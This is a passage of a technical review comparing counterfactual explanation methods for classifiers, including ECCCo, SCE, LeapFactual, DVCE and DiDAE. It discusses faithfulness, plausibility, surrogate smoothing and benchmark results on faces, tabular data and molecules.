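| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without the energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo without the set-size term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
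| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

On the plain ensemble, ECCCo's counterfactuals are about 7% closer to the model's samples than REVISE's, but more than three times as far from real records. They are even less plausible than those from the simple search, which doesn't try to be realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues think this accurately reflects a model that has learned the data poorly. REVISE's counterfactuals look much more plausible, at a distance of 0.58 from real records, and would not reveal the problem.

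The conflict between plausibility and faithfulness almost disappears on the joint energy ensemble. REVISE and ECCCo have practically the same unfaithfulness, and REVISE is slightly more plausible. By Altmeyer and colleagues' own measure, then, using a generative model does not reduce faithfulness here. They accept this, and say that the two goals can coincide if the classifier has learned a realistic representation of the data.

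The table also shows that without the energy term, ECCCo does no better than the simple search, while dropping the set-size term changes almost nothing. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute an important role to the set-size term across their experiments as a whole, but some of them left it out of their later work. The unfaithfulness score favours ECCCo because the method lowers the energy and the score measures the distance to samples also produced by lowering the energy.

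The MNIST experiments used a measure of structural difference between images instead of the ordinary distance, and the unfaithfulness scores hardly differed between methods. With the simple network, they ranged from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE. With LeNet-5, a convolutional network, ECCCo and REVISE both scored 0.248 and the worst method scored 0.250. Some of these gaps are large compared with the variation between runs, but it is unclear what a difference of 0.005 would mean to someone looking at the digits. By contrast, ECCCo's implausibility was clearly higher than REVISE's with the simple network, at 0.420 against 0.301.

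These results do not settle the question raised by the three sevens, because the unfaithfulness score does not distinguish a nearly invisible change from a redrawn digit. With the simple network, the average score is 0.247 for the search that returned an almost unchanged nine and 0.248 for REVISE.

### Whether predictions determine what is faithful

Using the energy has a more basic problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change any prediction. The factor exp(g(x)) cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the probabilities and the classification loss stay the same for every input. But the energy changes from −f_y(x) to −f_y(x) − g(x), and the distribution p_θ(x | y) changes with it.

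Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "seven" and "nine", and gives them logits of (4, 1) for image A and (6, 3) for image B. The difference is 3 in both cases, so both images have a 95% probability of being a seven. But B has the lower energy, and its density under p_θ is e² (about 7) times that of A, which makes it the more faithful seven. If we add 5 to both of A's logits, they become (9, 6), and A's density becomes e³ (about 20) times that of B. A is then the more faithful seven, although the classifier's probabilities for both images are unchanged.

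Srinivas and Fleuret made their argument about heat maps that mark important pixels, several years before ECCCo. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect with VGG19, a large image classifier. An altered version of the network gave the same probabilities as the original, but the heat maps computed from its logits were strongly distorted. The argument also applies to ECCCo because the energy is a logit with its sign reversed.

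The blond classifier from the earlier examples shows that predictions alone don't determine which images are most faithful to a class. Its single score f(x) corresponds to the difference between two logits. The logits for "blond" and "not blond" could be (f, 0) or (0, −f), and both give the same probabilities. In the first version, the energy of "not blond" is zero everywhere, so every image is an equally faithful example of a person who isn't blond. In the second, the energy is f(x), and the most faithful examples are those with the most negative scores.

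A suitable g can even make the disagreement with the generative approach go away. Suppose p(x) is the true density of inputs, and choose

g(x) = log p(x) − log Σⱼ exp(f_j(x))

The new density for the target class is then proportional to p(x) · p_θ(y | x). It is high for inputs that are common in the data and that the classifier confidently puts in the target class. These are roughly the inputs that a search with a good generative model looks for. Anyone with p(x) could build this new classifier from the old one without changing any decisions. By Altmeyer and colleagues' definition, the new classifier's faithful counterfactuals would be realistic.

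So the classifier's behaviour doesn't determine which counterfactuals are faithful in their sense. They could reply that their definition concerns what a model has learned about the data rather than its behaviour, and that two networks with identical predictions may have learned different things. There is some evidence that real logits contain information about the data. Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and found that bringing the density implied by the logits closer to that of the data made the gradients of the logits more informative. They suggest that ordinary training may accidentally bring the two densities somewhat closer.

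The strength of this reply depends on how the model was trained. A joint energy model learns to give low energy to real examples, so it is fair to test whether its energy matches the data. Ordinary classification training does not constrain g, because the loss is the same for every choice of g. A plain classifier's energy is therefore partly a by-product of its architecture and starting weights. The 1.94 on the plain housing ensemble may reflect this untrained energy rather than a failure to learn what matters for the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves warn that samples from this implicit density may be of limited use for interpreting a classifier.

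A rejected loan applicant has no reason to accept different explanations from two banks whose models make the same decision for every possible applicant. Bender and colleagues' two conditions avoid this problem because one concerns the data, the other concerns how the predicted class changes, and adding g affects neither.

### Changing the model

Whatever one makes of the energy, a developer may want a model whose faithful counterfactuals are also realistic. *Counterfactual Training*, by some of the researchers behind ECCCo, sets out to train one. During training, a search generates counterfactuals for some of the training examples, and the loss gains the term

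E(x⁺ | y) − E(x′ | y)

where x⁺ is a real example of the target class and x′ is a counterfactual for the same class. Minimising this term lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. The model thus learns to stop treating unrealistic counterfactuals as typical, and the two effects balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble the data. The method also uses points from early in the search, before any feature has changed by more than a small amount, as adversarial examples that should keep their original label.

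The paper compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets, using small networks and generating the final counterfactuals with ECCCo. The counterfactuals' average distance to real examples fell by about 59% on a synthetic dataset of concentric circles, by 10% to 11% on California Housing and two credit datasets, and by 6% on MNIST. It did not change significantly on the Adult census dataset or on a synthetic dataset with overlapping classes. The models also became much more robust to adversarial attacks.

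These figures cover only counterfactuals that reached the target class. After the new training, that share fell on some datasets, including from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on one of the credit datasets. *Counterfactual Training* attributes this to the removal of easy, unrealistic solutions and notes that a longer search would reach the target class more often. But the remaining counterfactuals may come from easier cases, which makes the 10% on that credit dataset harder to interpret.

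One of its findings supports the objection to generative models. Training worked best with counterfactuals generated by ECCCo, while REVISE often gave smaller improvements and was more likely to make plausibility worse. If REVISE's autoencoder has already made a counterfactual realistic, the counterfactual provides little information about which unrealistic inputs the model wrongly treats as typical, and this kind of training needs to correct those errors.

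Adversarial training alone can sometimes have a similar effect. In the bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, supervised by Altmeyer, Senthilkumar (2024) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks using a version of ECCCo without the set-size term. On MNIST, adversarial training made counterfactuals more plausible both at the decision boundary and further into the target class. On California Housing, the improvement was clear only at the boundary. The experiments were small, but they suggest that a model's decision boundary can become more sensible while its low-energy region remains far from the data.

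Counterfactuals produced after retraining explain the new model. In one experiment, *Counterfactual Training* also discouraged the model from using age, which applicants cannot change. On the credit-default data, a standard measure of the model's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. This may well be an improvement, but someone the old model rejected because of her age could not learn the reason from the new model's counterfactuals.

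### Going past the learned boundary

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same classifier but changes where the search for a counterfactual ends. A search that stops as soon as the decision flips ends at the classifier's learned boundary, which may differ from the true boundary between classes. On MNIST, this can produce a "six" without the features of a real six. Cao and colleagues therefore offer a version that continues into the target class, and call its results "reliable".

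LeapFactual edits the latent codes of a generative model using flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into realistic codes of a given class. Running this process backwards with the current label removes information about the class but keeps other features, such as handwriting style, and running it forwards with the target label then adds information about the new class. LeapFactual alternates the two in small steps, so that old and new features blend, and stops when the classifier predicts the target. The reliable version then takes further steps that move farther forwards than backwards, which strengthens the features of the target class.

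Cao and colleagues tested the difference on galaxy photographs in ten classes. They trained a weak classifier on 20% of the training data, generated counterfactuals towards every other class, and used these as extra training data, labelled with their target classes. The weak classifier was 81.1% accurate. Adding all the standard counterfactuals lowered this to 79.7%, while adding all the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. Training on the full dataset gave 85.3%, so the reliable counterfactuals closed about a third of the gap.

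The drop occurs because the learned boundary can be in the wrong place, and a counterfactual just beyond it may then still belong to its original class. Labelling that counterfactual with the target class teaches the new classifier the old one's mistake. The counterfactual is harmful as training data, but it can still be an accurate explanation, because the old classifier did change its decision there.

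The reliable version can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose a beard is enough to turn "blond" into "not blond". A search that stops as soon as the label changes returns the bearded blond woman, and the error is obvious. Further steps towards "not blond" would probably darken her hair as well, since most people in that class have dark hair. The final portrait would be a better example of its class, but it would not show that the beard alone was enough to change the label. Classifiers with different flaws could produce much the same portrait, just as perfect classifiers share all their counterfactuals under Artelt and Hammer's definition.

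A reliable counterfactual therefore reveals more about the classes than about the classifier, which may be what an astronomer wants. It still depends on the classifier, because Cao and colleagues train the flow with the classifier's predictions as labels. The extra steps move the counterfactual towards typical members of the predicted class, and these are typical of the true class only if the classifier is mostly right. The steps also change more of the original, raising the average relative change in a digit's area from 0.17 to 0.23 on a version of MNIST with measured stroke shapes. For an audit, it makes sense to keep the counterfactuals from both before and after the extra steps, since a visible difference between them can point to a misplaced boundary.

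### What a generative model can hide

A method like REVISE still has to change the classifier's prediction. The autoencoder limits which changes the search can find, but it cannot make the classifier respond to them. A realistic seven from REVISE is therefore evidence of how the classifier treats that image, but not that it would reject an unrealistic seven. The warning from Altmeyer and colleagues is justified against anyone who concludes that it would.

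The two-part view of fidelity doesn't depend on that conclusion, and its proponents also prefer a crude but revealing counterfactual to one that only looks realistic. Bender, Kunz and colleagues even leave realism scores such as FID out of their evaluation. ECCCo's counterfactuals for the plain housing ensemble could still be useful to a developer who wants to know which strange records the model would accept, but they are a poor answer for someone who asks why the model put a particular house in the lower class.

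The objection is stronger when the generative model cannot produce some realistic inputs. In one experiment, Bender, Kunz and colleagues selected CelebA photographs so that sex predicted the "blond" label in 98% of the training images. A generative model trained on the same images would have very few examples of blond men. A counterfactual search using this model might therefore change sex and hair colour together every time, and the results would look natural. Nobody could tell which change had flipped the classifier's prediction, so the generative model would have hidden the classifier's use of sex as a shortcut.

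This fails to meet the plausibility condition properly, since blond men exist and a search should be able to reach them. ECCCo avoids the problem by not using a generative model, but it depends on the energy instead. One can also test for the problem before searching by passing real photographs of blond men through the generative model and checking whether the outputs still show blond men.

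## How a search can find changes that meet both conditions

A generative model can keep a search among realistic inputs, but the search may still end in a small pocket like the one around B in the earlier example. Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to avoid both unrealistic inputs and these pockets. Like ACE, it filters gradients through a diffusion model, but it takes those gradients from a smoothed imitation of the classifier.

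### How SCE works

Take the portrait x of the blond woman, to which the classifier f gives a positive score. SCE searches for a counterfactual as follows:

1. Train a surrogate classifier f̂ to imitate f while keeping its gradients smooth. The same surrogate serves for every portrait.
2. Start with z = x.
3. Add noise to z, let the diffusion model remove it, and apply f̂ to the result. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score.
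4. Block changes that an earlier counterfactual for the same portrait has already used.
5. Restore the original pixels wherever z has hardly changed.
6. Apply the original classifier f to z. If f(z) < τ, return z. Otherwise go back to step 3.

As in ACE, the gradient in step 3 gives very little weight to pixel patterns that the diffusion model wipes out. ACE also restores pixels with RePaint, the procedure used in step 5, but only once, after the search, when it may remove part of the change that flipped the decision. SCE uses RePaint at every step, so the rest of the search can make up for anything lost. A penalty on the total change also keeps the edit small. Step 4 is meant to achieve sufficiency. If the first counterfactual darkened the woman's hair, the next one has to use something else, such as a beard. Bender and colleagues generated only one or two counterfactuals per image, because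 few images allow more that are distinct.

The surrogate learns from the outputs of f, with several additions to ordinary training. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, explain what each one contributes:

- **Adversarial examples.** For each training image, an attack finds the small change that most increases the surrogate's error, and the surrogate learns to keep its answer anyway. This limits how abruptly its score can change near the training images.
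- **MixUp.** Training includes blends of two images with equally blended labels. A mixture of 70% blond portrait and 30% dark-haired portrait gets the label "70% blond". The score then changes almost linearly between examples.
- **Label smoothing.** The surrogate learns from slightly uncertain labels, such as 95% "blond" instead of 100%. This discourages extreme scores and the steep gradients that come with them.
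- **Smooth activation functions.** Many networks use the function ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input becomes positive. SCE combines two alternatives: Softplus, which bends gradually, and LeakyReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs so that the gradient doesn't vanish there.

### What smoothing does to the pocket

Bender and colleagues describe the ideal version of smoothing as a convolution, g = (∇f) * k. The convolution replaces the gradient at each point with a weighted average of the gradients around it, where the kernel k sets the weights. The result is the same as smoothing the score f first and then taking its gradient.

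In the earlier example, x1 measured how light the hair is and x2 the strength of an unrealistic pixel pattern. The score was x1 + 5·x2, minus a narrow dip of depth 1.5 at x1 = 1. A Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves the linear part unchanged. The dip is itself a Gaussian curve with a variance of 0.005, and the kernel adds its own variance of 0.25. The dip therefore becomes wider, and its depth shrinks by a factor of √(0.005/0.255), or about 0.14. The smoothed score is

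f̂ = x1 + 5·x2 − 0.21·exp(−(x1 − 1)²/0.51)

At x1 = 1 the score rises from −0.5 to about 0.79, so the pocket is gone. The boundary on the line of realistic inputs moves only slightly, from 0 to about 0.03.

Smoothing the score can keep a search from getting stuck. Suppose the search starts at the factual, x1 = 2, and moves along the line by gradient descent. The original score has a local minimum of about −0.5 inside the pocket, where a search that takes small enough steps gets stuck. The smoothed score keeps falling from x1 = 2 to the boundary and beyond, with a slope between 0.75 and 1.25.

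The smoothed gradient would therefore carry the search through the pocket, but the stopping test can still end it there. The pocket is about 0.13 wide, so a search with steps of about 0.1 will land in it, and the original score there is negative. SCE would then stop if τ = 0 and return a fragile counterfactual much like B, whereas τ = −0.6 would make it continue to somewhere between −0.6 and −0.7, close to the robust counterfactual C. This example needs both the smoothed gradient and the lower threshold, because descent on the original score would never reach −0.6. Requiring f̂ to flip as well would be a simple extra safeguard, since it rules out the pocket for any τ.

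Smoothing does not change the classifier's response to the pixel pattern, because averaging a linear function leaves it unchanged. The implausible counterfactual D still has a smoothed score of about −3, so the search also needs the diffusion model. Any kernel with a standard deviation above about 0.08 would remove this pocket, but a wide kernel also removes real distinctions that depend on fine detail.

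Averaging the gradient over many nearby points at every step would be slow for images, so Bender and colleagues train a surrogate instead. Its training only approximates a convolution. Zeid and Bender tested whether it has a similar effect by changing only the source of the gradients for CelebA's "blond" label. With the gradients of f itself, the non-adversarial rate was 44.4%. SmoothGrad, which closely approximates the convolution by averaging the gradients of f over noisy copies of the image, raised it to 80.0%. The smoothed surrogate reached 86.7%.

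The gap between 80.0% and 86.7% is hard to interpret because the classifier used to test the flips was trained in much the same way as the surrogate that guided the search, an advantage SmoothGrad did not have. SmoothGrad's improvement over the raw gradients is therefore better evidence that smoothing leads to flips that carry over to another classifier.

### Removing one part of SCE at a time

Bender and colleagues tested the parts of SCE by removing one mechanism at a time. They used Square, the artificial dataset in which the classifier relies mainly on background brightness. The table gives their results in percent.

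| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 |
| Without the diffusion filter on gradients | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 |
| Without pixel restoration and the size penalty | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 |
| Without blocking of repeated changes | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| Without smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Without the diffusion filter, about half the attempts flip the classifier, and fewer than half of those also flip a second classifier. Only about 20% of all attempts flip both, compared with 96% for the complete method. These attempts still use the surrogate, so its smoothing does not make up for the missing filter.

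Without smoothing, the search almost never flips the classifier, so the non-adversarial rate of 50% is weak evidence. If there were 100 attempts, this rate would mean that one of only two flips was non-adversarial, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 99%. Bender and colleagues leave this version out of their ranking for the same reason.

These results suggest that smoothing helps on Square mainly by keeping the search from getting stuck, rather than by preventing fragile flips, as the pocket might suggest. Without smoothing, the search produced hardly any flips. If fragile flips were the main danger, it should have produced many that fail on the second classifier. Bender and colleagues say that methods without smoothing get stuck on plateaus or in local minima, as the search on the original score did at x1 = 1. The evidence that smoothing also prevents fragile flips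 comes mainly from Zeid and Bender's test on faces.

Pixel restoration matters for fidelity as well as understandability. Removing both the restoration and the size penalty barely changes the non-adversarial rate, which measures whether the flips carry over, but it lowers the dominant rate to 25.8%. The counterfactuals then change the background only about a quarter as often as the classifier's prediction follows it.

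### Guidance from a robust classifier

SCE smooths an imitation of the classifier. An older approach makes the classifier itself robust. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, search directly among the pixels, with no generative model:

x⁽ᵗ⁾ = the image z with the highest confidence for class t, subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

With an ordinary classifier, this search is an adversarial attack, and in one example it made the classifier very confident by adding only fine noise. When the classifier has been trained to resist small attacks, the same search produces features such as pointed ears on a cat or antlers on a deer.

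The example with two features shows how such training can help. The training evaluates the classifier on the worst input within some radius of each image. For a linear score w·x, the worst input within radius ε scores ε‖w‖ lower than the original. Leaving the pocket aside, w is (1, 5), with length about 5.1. With a radius of 0.2, the score of a realistic input at x1 = 0.5 can therefore drop to about −0.52, which changes its class. If the weight on the pixel pattern were zero, the worst score would be 0.3. The weight on the pattern never helps with realistic inputs and makes attacks easier, so training pushes it towards zero.

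Augustin, Meinke and Hein add a second requirement in their training method, RATIO. The classifier must give all classes equal probability on images unrelated to any of them, even under an attack designed to raise its confidence. High confidence should then appear only with recognisable features of a class.

Robustness reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier classified 96.2% of test images correctly, while the recommended version of RATIO classified 93.5% correctly. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 81.5% and 74.4%. On larger photographs, the counterfactuals showed the right features but often looked synthetic because they were out of place. The method also cannot explain an ordinary classifier.

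Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use a robust classifier as a guide for explaining an ordinary one. Their method, DVCE, starts from a half-noised version of the image and denoises it while pushing it towards the target class. At each step it computes two gradients, v from the classifier under explanation and w from the robust classifier. If they differ by more than 30°, DVCE moves in the direction

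u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. The direction u is the edge of a cone around v on the side facing w, so Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues call this a cone projection. A small step along u still raises the explained classifier's score for the target class, by cos 30° or about 87% of what an equally long step along v would achieve.

That figure may understate the robust classifier's influence. Much of v can be noise that the diffusion model removes, and the visible change then comes largely from w. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients during the search for 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. DVCE therefore almost always uses the projection, and the paper concludes that the resulting changes can't be attributed to the explained classifier alone.

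Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* by using a network with random weights. Its gradients contain no information about the classes, so a faithful method should not produce meaningful changes. The network never put an image in the target class, but five other classifiers did so for 14% to 23% of the images. Without the cone projection, these rates fell to at most 4%.

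Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that the explained classifier does not put in the target class. This check would have removed all the images made for the random network, but it doesn't catch an image that an ordinary classifier accepts even though its main features came from the robust classifier. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use a robust classifier. It uses a visual explanation of the original decision to choose the region to edit, prunes the explained classifier's own gradient, and combines the result with a diffusion model.

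### Searching inside a pretrained generator

SCE and DVCE need a diffusion model trained on suitable images. Zeid and Bender's SCE-LITE-HQ instead uses large pretrained generators without adapting them to the task. It uses Stable Diffusion 3, a general-purpose image generator, for photographs and PathLDM, a histopathology generator, for tissue samples.

The search takes place in the generator's compressed latent space. SCE-LITE-HQ encodes the image as z₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

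z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

Here t is the share of noise. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a velocity v, ideally ε − z₀, which points from the clean code to the noise. Subtracting t·v from z_t then gives z₀, so the clean code can be estimated in a single calculation at any stage. SCE-LITE-HQ decodes this estimate into an image, applies a smoothed surrogate to it, and uses the gradient to adjust z_t. Unlike SCE, it therefore doesn't have to send gradients back through the whole denoising chain. One mask restores the original codes in regions that changed little, and a second blocks regions that earlier counterfactuals have used.

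A general-purpose generator may also reduce the risk that realistic counterfactuals hide a shortcut, because its huge, varied training set probably includes many blond men. The method also works at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where it changed eye colour along with hair colour. Zeid and Bender take this as a sign that the classifier uses blue eyes as a cue for blondness. FastDiME, a faster version of DiME that works at a lower resolution, did not reveal this cue.

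Unlike SCE, the published algorithm runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the decoded image without applying the original classifier to it. Anyone who uses it as written has to check afterwards whether the classifier's prediction flipped.

### One edit along one component

Bender, Kunz and colleagues do without a step-by-step search. Their method, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), describes each image by a vector from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on varied images. A "dictionary" lists directions in the space of these vectors, and ideally each direction corresponds to one concept, such as hair colour. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from methods that look for structure without labels. DiDAE finds how strongly each direction is present in the image and changes one of these coefficients:

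z′ = z + (c′ − c)·v

where v is the direction, c its current coefficient and c′ the new one. The value of c′ is the highest or lowest coefficient in a set of validation images. A diffusion decoder then turns z′ back into an image. It also receives a separate code for details that the vector leaves out, such as pose and texture. With the inversion used for the main experiments, decoding the unedited vector reproduces the original image exactly, so reconstruction errors don't get mixed up with the edit.

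To choose between the highest and lowest values, DiDAE fits a linear model to the vectors to imitate the classifier. Suppose this model gives the blond portrait a score of 1.2. The portrait's coefficient for dark hair is −1, the highest in the validation images is 3, and each unit lowers the score by 0.5. Raising the coefficient to 3 brings the score to 1.2 − 4 × 0.5 = −0.8, which crosses the boundary. For a beard, the portrait's coefficient is −0.5, the highest is 1.5, and each unit lowers the score by 0.3, so the largest allowed edit brings the score only to 0.6 and does not cross the boundary. DiDAE always makes the largest allowed edit, even if a smaller one would cross the boundary.

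In the example with x1 and x2, this rule works well if the dictionary separates hair from the pixel pattern. Realistic inputs all have x2 = 0, so the pattern's observed range has no width and the method cannot use the pattern. Hair lightness ranges from −3 to 3, so the edit moves the factual from 2 to −3. It passes over the pocket and ends far beyond the boundary. The result is plausible and robust, but twice as far from the factual as C.

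The guarantee is weaker with many components, because each coefficient can stay within its observed range while the combination may not occur in any real image. For example, a full beard and a small child's face are each realistic, but not together. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the range "a trust region rather than a manifold guarantee". The range also depends on the most extreme validation image, so one outlier can make it much too wide.

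DiDAE can also rank the directions in a dictionary by how much a classifier relies on them. It first looks for latent flips, which are edits that cross the decision boundary of the linear imitation. It then decodes these edits and gives the resulting images to the real classifier. An edit counts as a verified flip only if the real decision changes and re-encoding the new image shows that the intended coefficient moved in the right direction.

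Verification can change the ranking considerably. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats and selected its training images so that water jets would become a shortcut. The direction for water jets produced 444 latent flips, of which 109 changed the real classifier's decision after decoding and 92 passed both checks. A direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second-highest number of latent flips, 309, but only four passed both checks. Without verification, it would have looked like an important cue.

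Even when a flip is verified, something other than the named component may have caused it. The intended coefficient only has to move in the right direction, and the check does not limit how much the other coefficients change. In a test with freight cars and passenger cars, edits along the direction for railway tracks often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails. The classifier did respond to the new image, but the flip alone could not show which part of the scene had caused it.

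### Whether the surrogate explains the right model

One objection to using a smoothed surrogate is that SCE then explains the surrogate instead of f, which the user asked about. The concern also applies to other kinds of explanation. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes smooth surrogates as a common part of gradient-based methods, which use them to improve visual quality. The resulting image may be clearer but reflect a simpler function than the one the network computes.

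SCE handles this objection well because it uses the surrogate to propose changes and the original classifier, f, to accept them. In the smoothed example, the surrogate classifies an input at x1 = 0.02 as "not blond", but f still classifies it as "blond", so SCE would continue past it. If f never responded to the proposed changes, the search would fail and the low flip rate would reveal the problem. Every accepted counterfactual therefore correctly shows that f puts x in one class and x̃ in the other.

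But the test does not show that both classifiers flip for the same reason. Suppose the surrogate responds to hair colour, and darkening the hair also removes some of the woman's makeup. The original classifier might flip because of the makeup. One could check this by restoring the hair and the makeup separately and applying f to each version.

Cues that the surrogate f̂ did not learn are harder to find. If f relies partly on a fine detail that smoothing removes, nothing guides the search to change that detail. Testing the counterfactuals that the search proposes cannot reveal the one it missed. f and f̂ can agree closely on ordinary images even when f̂ misses such a cue.

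The objection applies less to SCE than to DVCE, whose robust classifier was never trained to imitate the classifier being explained. SmoothGrad largely avoids it, because every gradient it averages comes from f itself. SmoothGrad had a non-adversarial rate of 80.0% in Zeid and Bender's test, so it seems a reasonable choice when faithfulness to the original classifier matters more than speed. But it also averages away fine detail, so it could miss some of the same cues.

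Developers who control the training can also smooth the model they intend to use, but this isn't an option for a model already in use. *Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization* (2026) takes several measures to smooth a model that predicts protein properties. One is training on small changes to a protein's numerical representation that leave the decoded protein unchanged, so the model learns to ignore them. Together, the measures reduced the size of the gradients by a factor of up to four, and the model separated the classes at least as well as before. The search then uses gradients from the same model that makes the predictions.

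## What tests of current methods show, and what their scores miss

Nobody can check the conditions for fidelity directly on photographs, so benchmarks rely on indirect scores, mainly the non-adversarial rate (NA), the share of flips that a surrogate classifier reproduces. Three recent benchmarks report NA, two for images and one for graphs. Sidney Bender co-wrote all three, and each also introduces a new method, so the people who ran the comparisons had a stake in the outcome.

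### Planted cues in the 2025 benchmark

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with DiME, ACE and FastDiME in six settings. Two of them use ordinary CelebA faces, which the classifier sorts by "smiling" or by "blond". In the other four, the training data contain a false cue that the classifier can learn:

- **Smiling faces with a tag.** The researchers pasted a mark like a copyright notice into the bottom right corner of the photographs, in such a way that it correlates with smiling. They used this dataset twice, with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and with a vision transformer.
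- **Square.** The false cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Camelyon17.** These are microscope images of tissue, benign or malignant. All the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the classifier can go by traces of the hospital.

A planted cue is useful because the researchers know in advance what a good explanation ought to reveal.

The tag sharply lowered DiME's NA. On ordinary smiling faces, DiME flipped the classifier every time and had an NA of 91.0%. With the tag and ResNet-18, it still flipped 88.5% of the faces, but its NA was only 12.4%, so about 11% of its attempts flipped both classifiers. In the same test, SCE flipped 94.0% and had an NA of 100%. The two methods would have looked nearly equal on flip rate alone. SCE did less well against the vision transformer, where it flipped 66.5% of the faces with an NA of 63.9%, so about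 42% of its attempts flipped both classifiers.

On Square, ACE also had an NA of 100%, but it flipped only 3.4% of the images. These were probably the easiest cases, and we can learn little from them about the other 96.6%. SCE flipped every image there, with an NA of 96.1%. Bender and colleagues report that SCE ranked first on NA in five of the six settings, which is correct only if we disregard ACE's score on Square.

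### High scores for unrealistic faces

In October 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues published a benchmark of DiDAE and five other methods. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on the CelebA photographs in which sex nearly always predicts the "blond" label, gave each method two attempts per factual, and changed several of the scores. Their results therefore can't be compared with those from 2025.

The table gives results in percent for five of the methods on this task. DAE is a diffusion autoencoder that moves all images along a single direction for each classifier. NAFR is the share of factuals for which a counterfactual flips both the classifier and the surrogate. Gain is the share of the classifier's remaining error that disappears after retraining using the counterfactuals. The ± figures are standard deviations over repeats of the whole pipeline with different random seeds.

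| Method | Seeds | NAFR | NA | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAE | 4 | 53.6 ± 2.3 | 95.4 ± 2.9 | 5.0 ± 13.8 |
| DiME | 1 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 16.0 |
| FastDiME | 4 | 8.4 ± 2.2 | 28.5 ± 9.3 | 13.1 ± 3.2 |
| SCE | 1 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 4 | 58.9 ± 1.3 | 82.7 ± 2.6 | 35.5 ± 2.3 |

DiME, ACE and SCE ran only once on this task, because each seed takes days of computing time.

SCE is the best method in the table by NA and NAFR. Bender, Kunz and colleagues also published every attempt by every method on sixteen randomly drawn factuals. SCE reliably flipped the classifier's decision on these faces, but often by adding masks and textures that no real face has. DiDAE changed hair colour or sex and the results still looked like photographs, but the decision often stayed the same.

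Publishing a random sample is much better than publishing selected successes, but this one has only sixteen faces, and DiDAE's developers judged them and did not report how many SCE images were unrealistic. The sample shows that a method can have an NA of 96.5% while many of its counterfactuals are visibly implausible, but not how common this is.

### Counterfactual molecules

Software can test whether a molecule obeys the rules of bonding, but no such check exists for faces. Bechtoldt and Bender used RDKit, a standard chemistry program, to test molecules in their August 2026 study. Their method, GDCE-I, records the random choices with which a diffusion model would reproduce the original graph, then replays them while steering towards the other class. They compared it with five other methods on the same classifiers.

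One of their datasets, Benzene, consists of molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs of 100 molecules. NA is a percentage of flips, and the other columns are percentages of all molecules attempted. "Bond-aware" marks a second classifier that also uses bond types.

| Method | Flips the classifier | NA | Flips both classifiers | Flips both and is valid |
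| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CF² | 56.6 | 97.2 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| XPlore | 67.0 | 89.3 | 59.8 | 20.6 |
| D4Explainer | 29.0 | 100.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| GDCE-I | 88.8 | 96.6 | 85.8 | 36.0 |
| UCExplainer, bond-aware | 55.8 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| GDCE-I, bond-aware | 94.8 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 28.6 |

The validity figures in the last column are shares of all attempts, and they count a molecule only if RDKit accepts it and it flips both classifiers, although Bechtoldt and Bender define their score as the share of counterfactuals that RDKit accepts. D4Explainer scored only 29.0% because it failed to flip the other 71%. All the flips it did make transferred to the surrogate and were valid molecules. GDCE-I produced more valid counterfactuals overall, at 36.0%, but only 42% of its transferring flips were valid (36.0/85.8). RDKit also rejects about 11% of the original molecules, because the dataset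 cuts molecules off at 25 atoms, which breaks some rings.

*Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) measured validity over all generated molecules, including those that did not reach the target. Validity fell from 59% to 16% as the search added more noise to the original molecule and so changed more of it.

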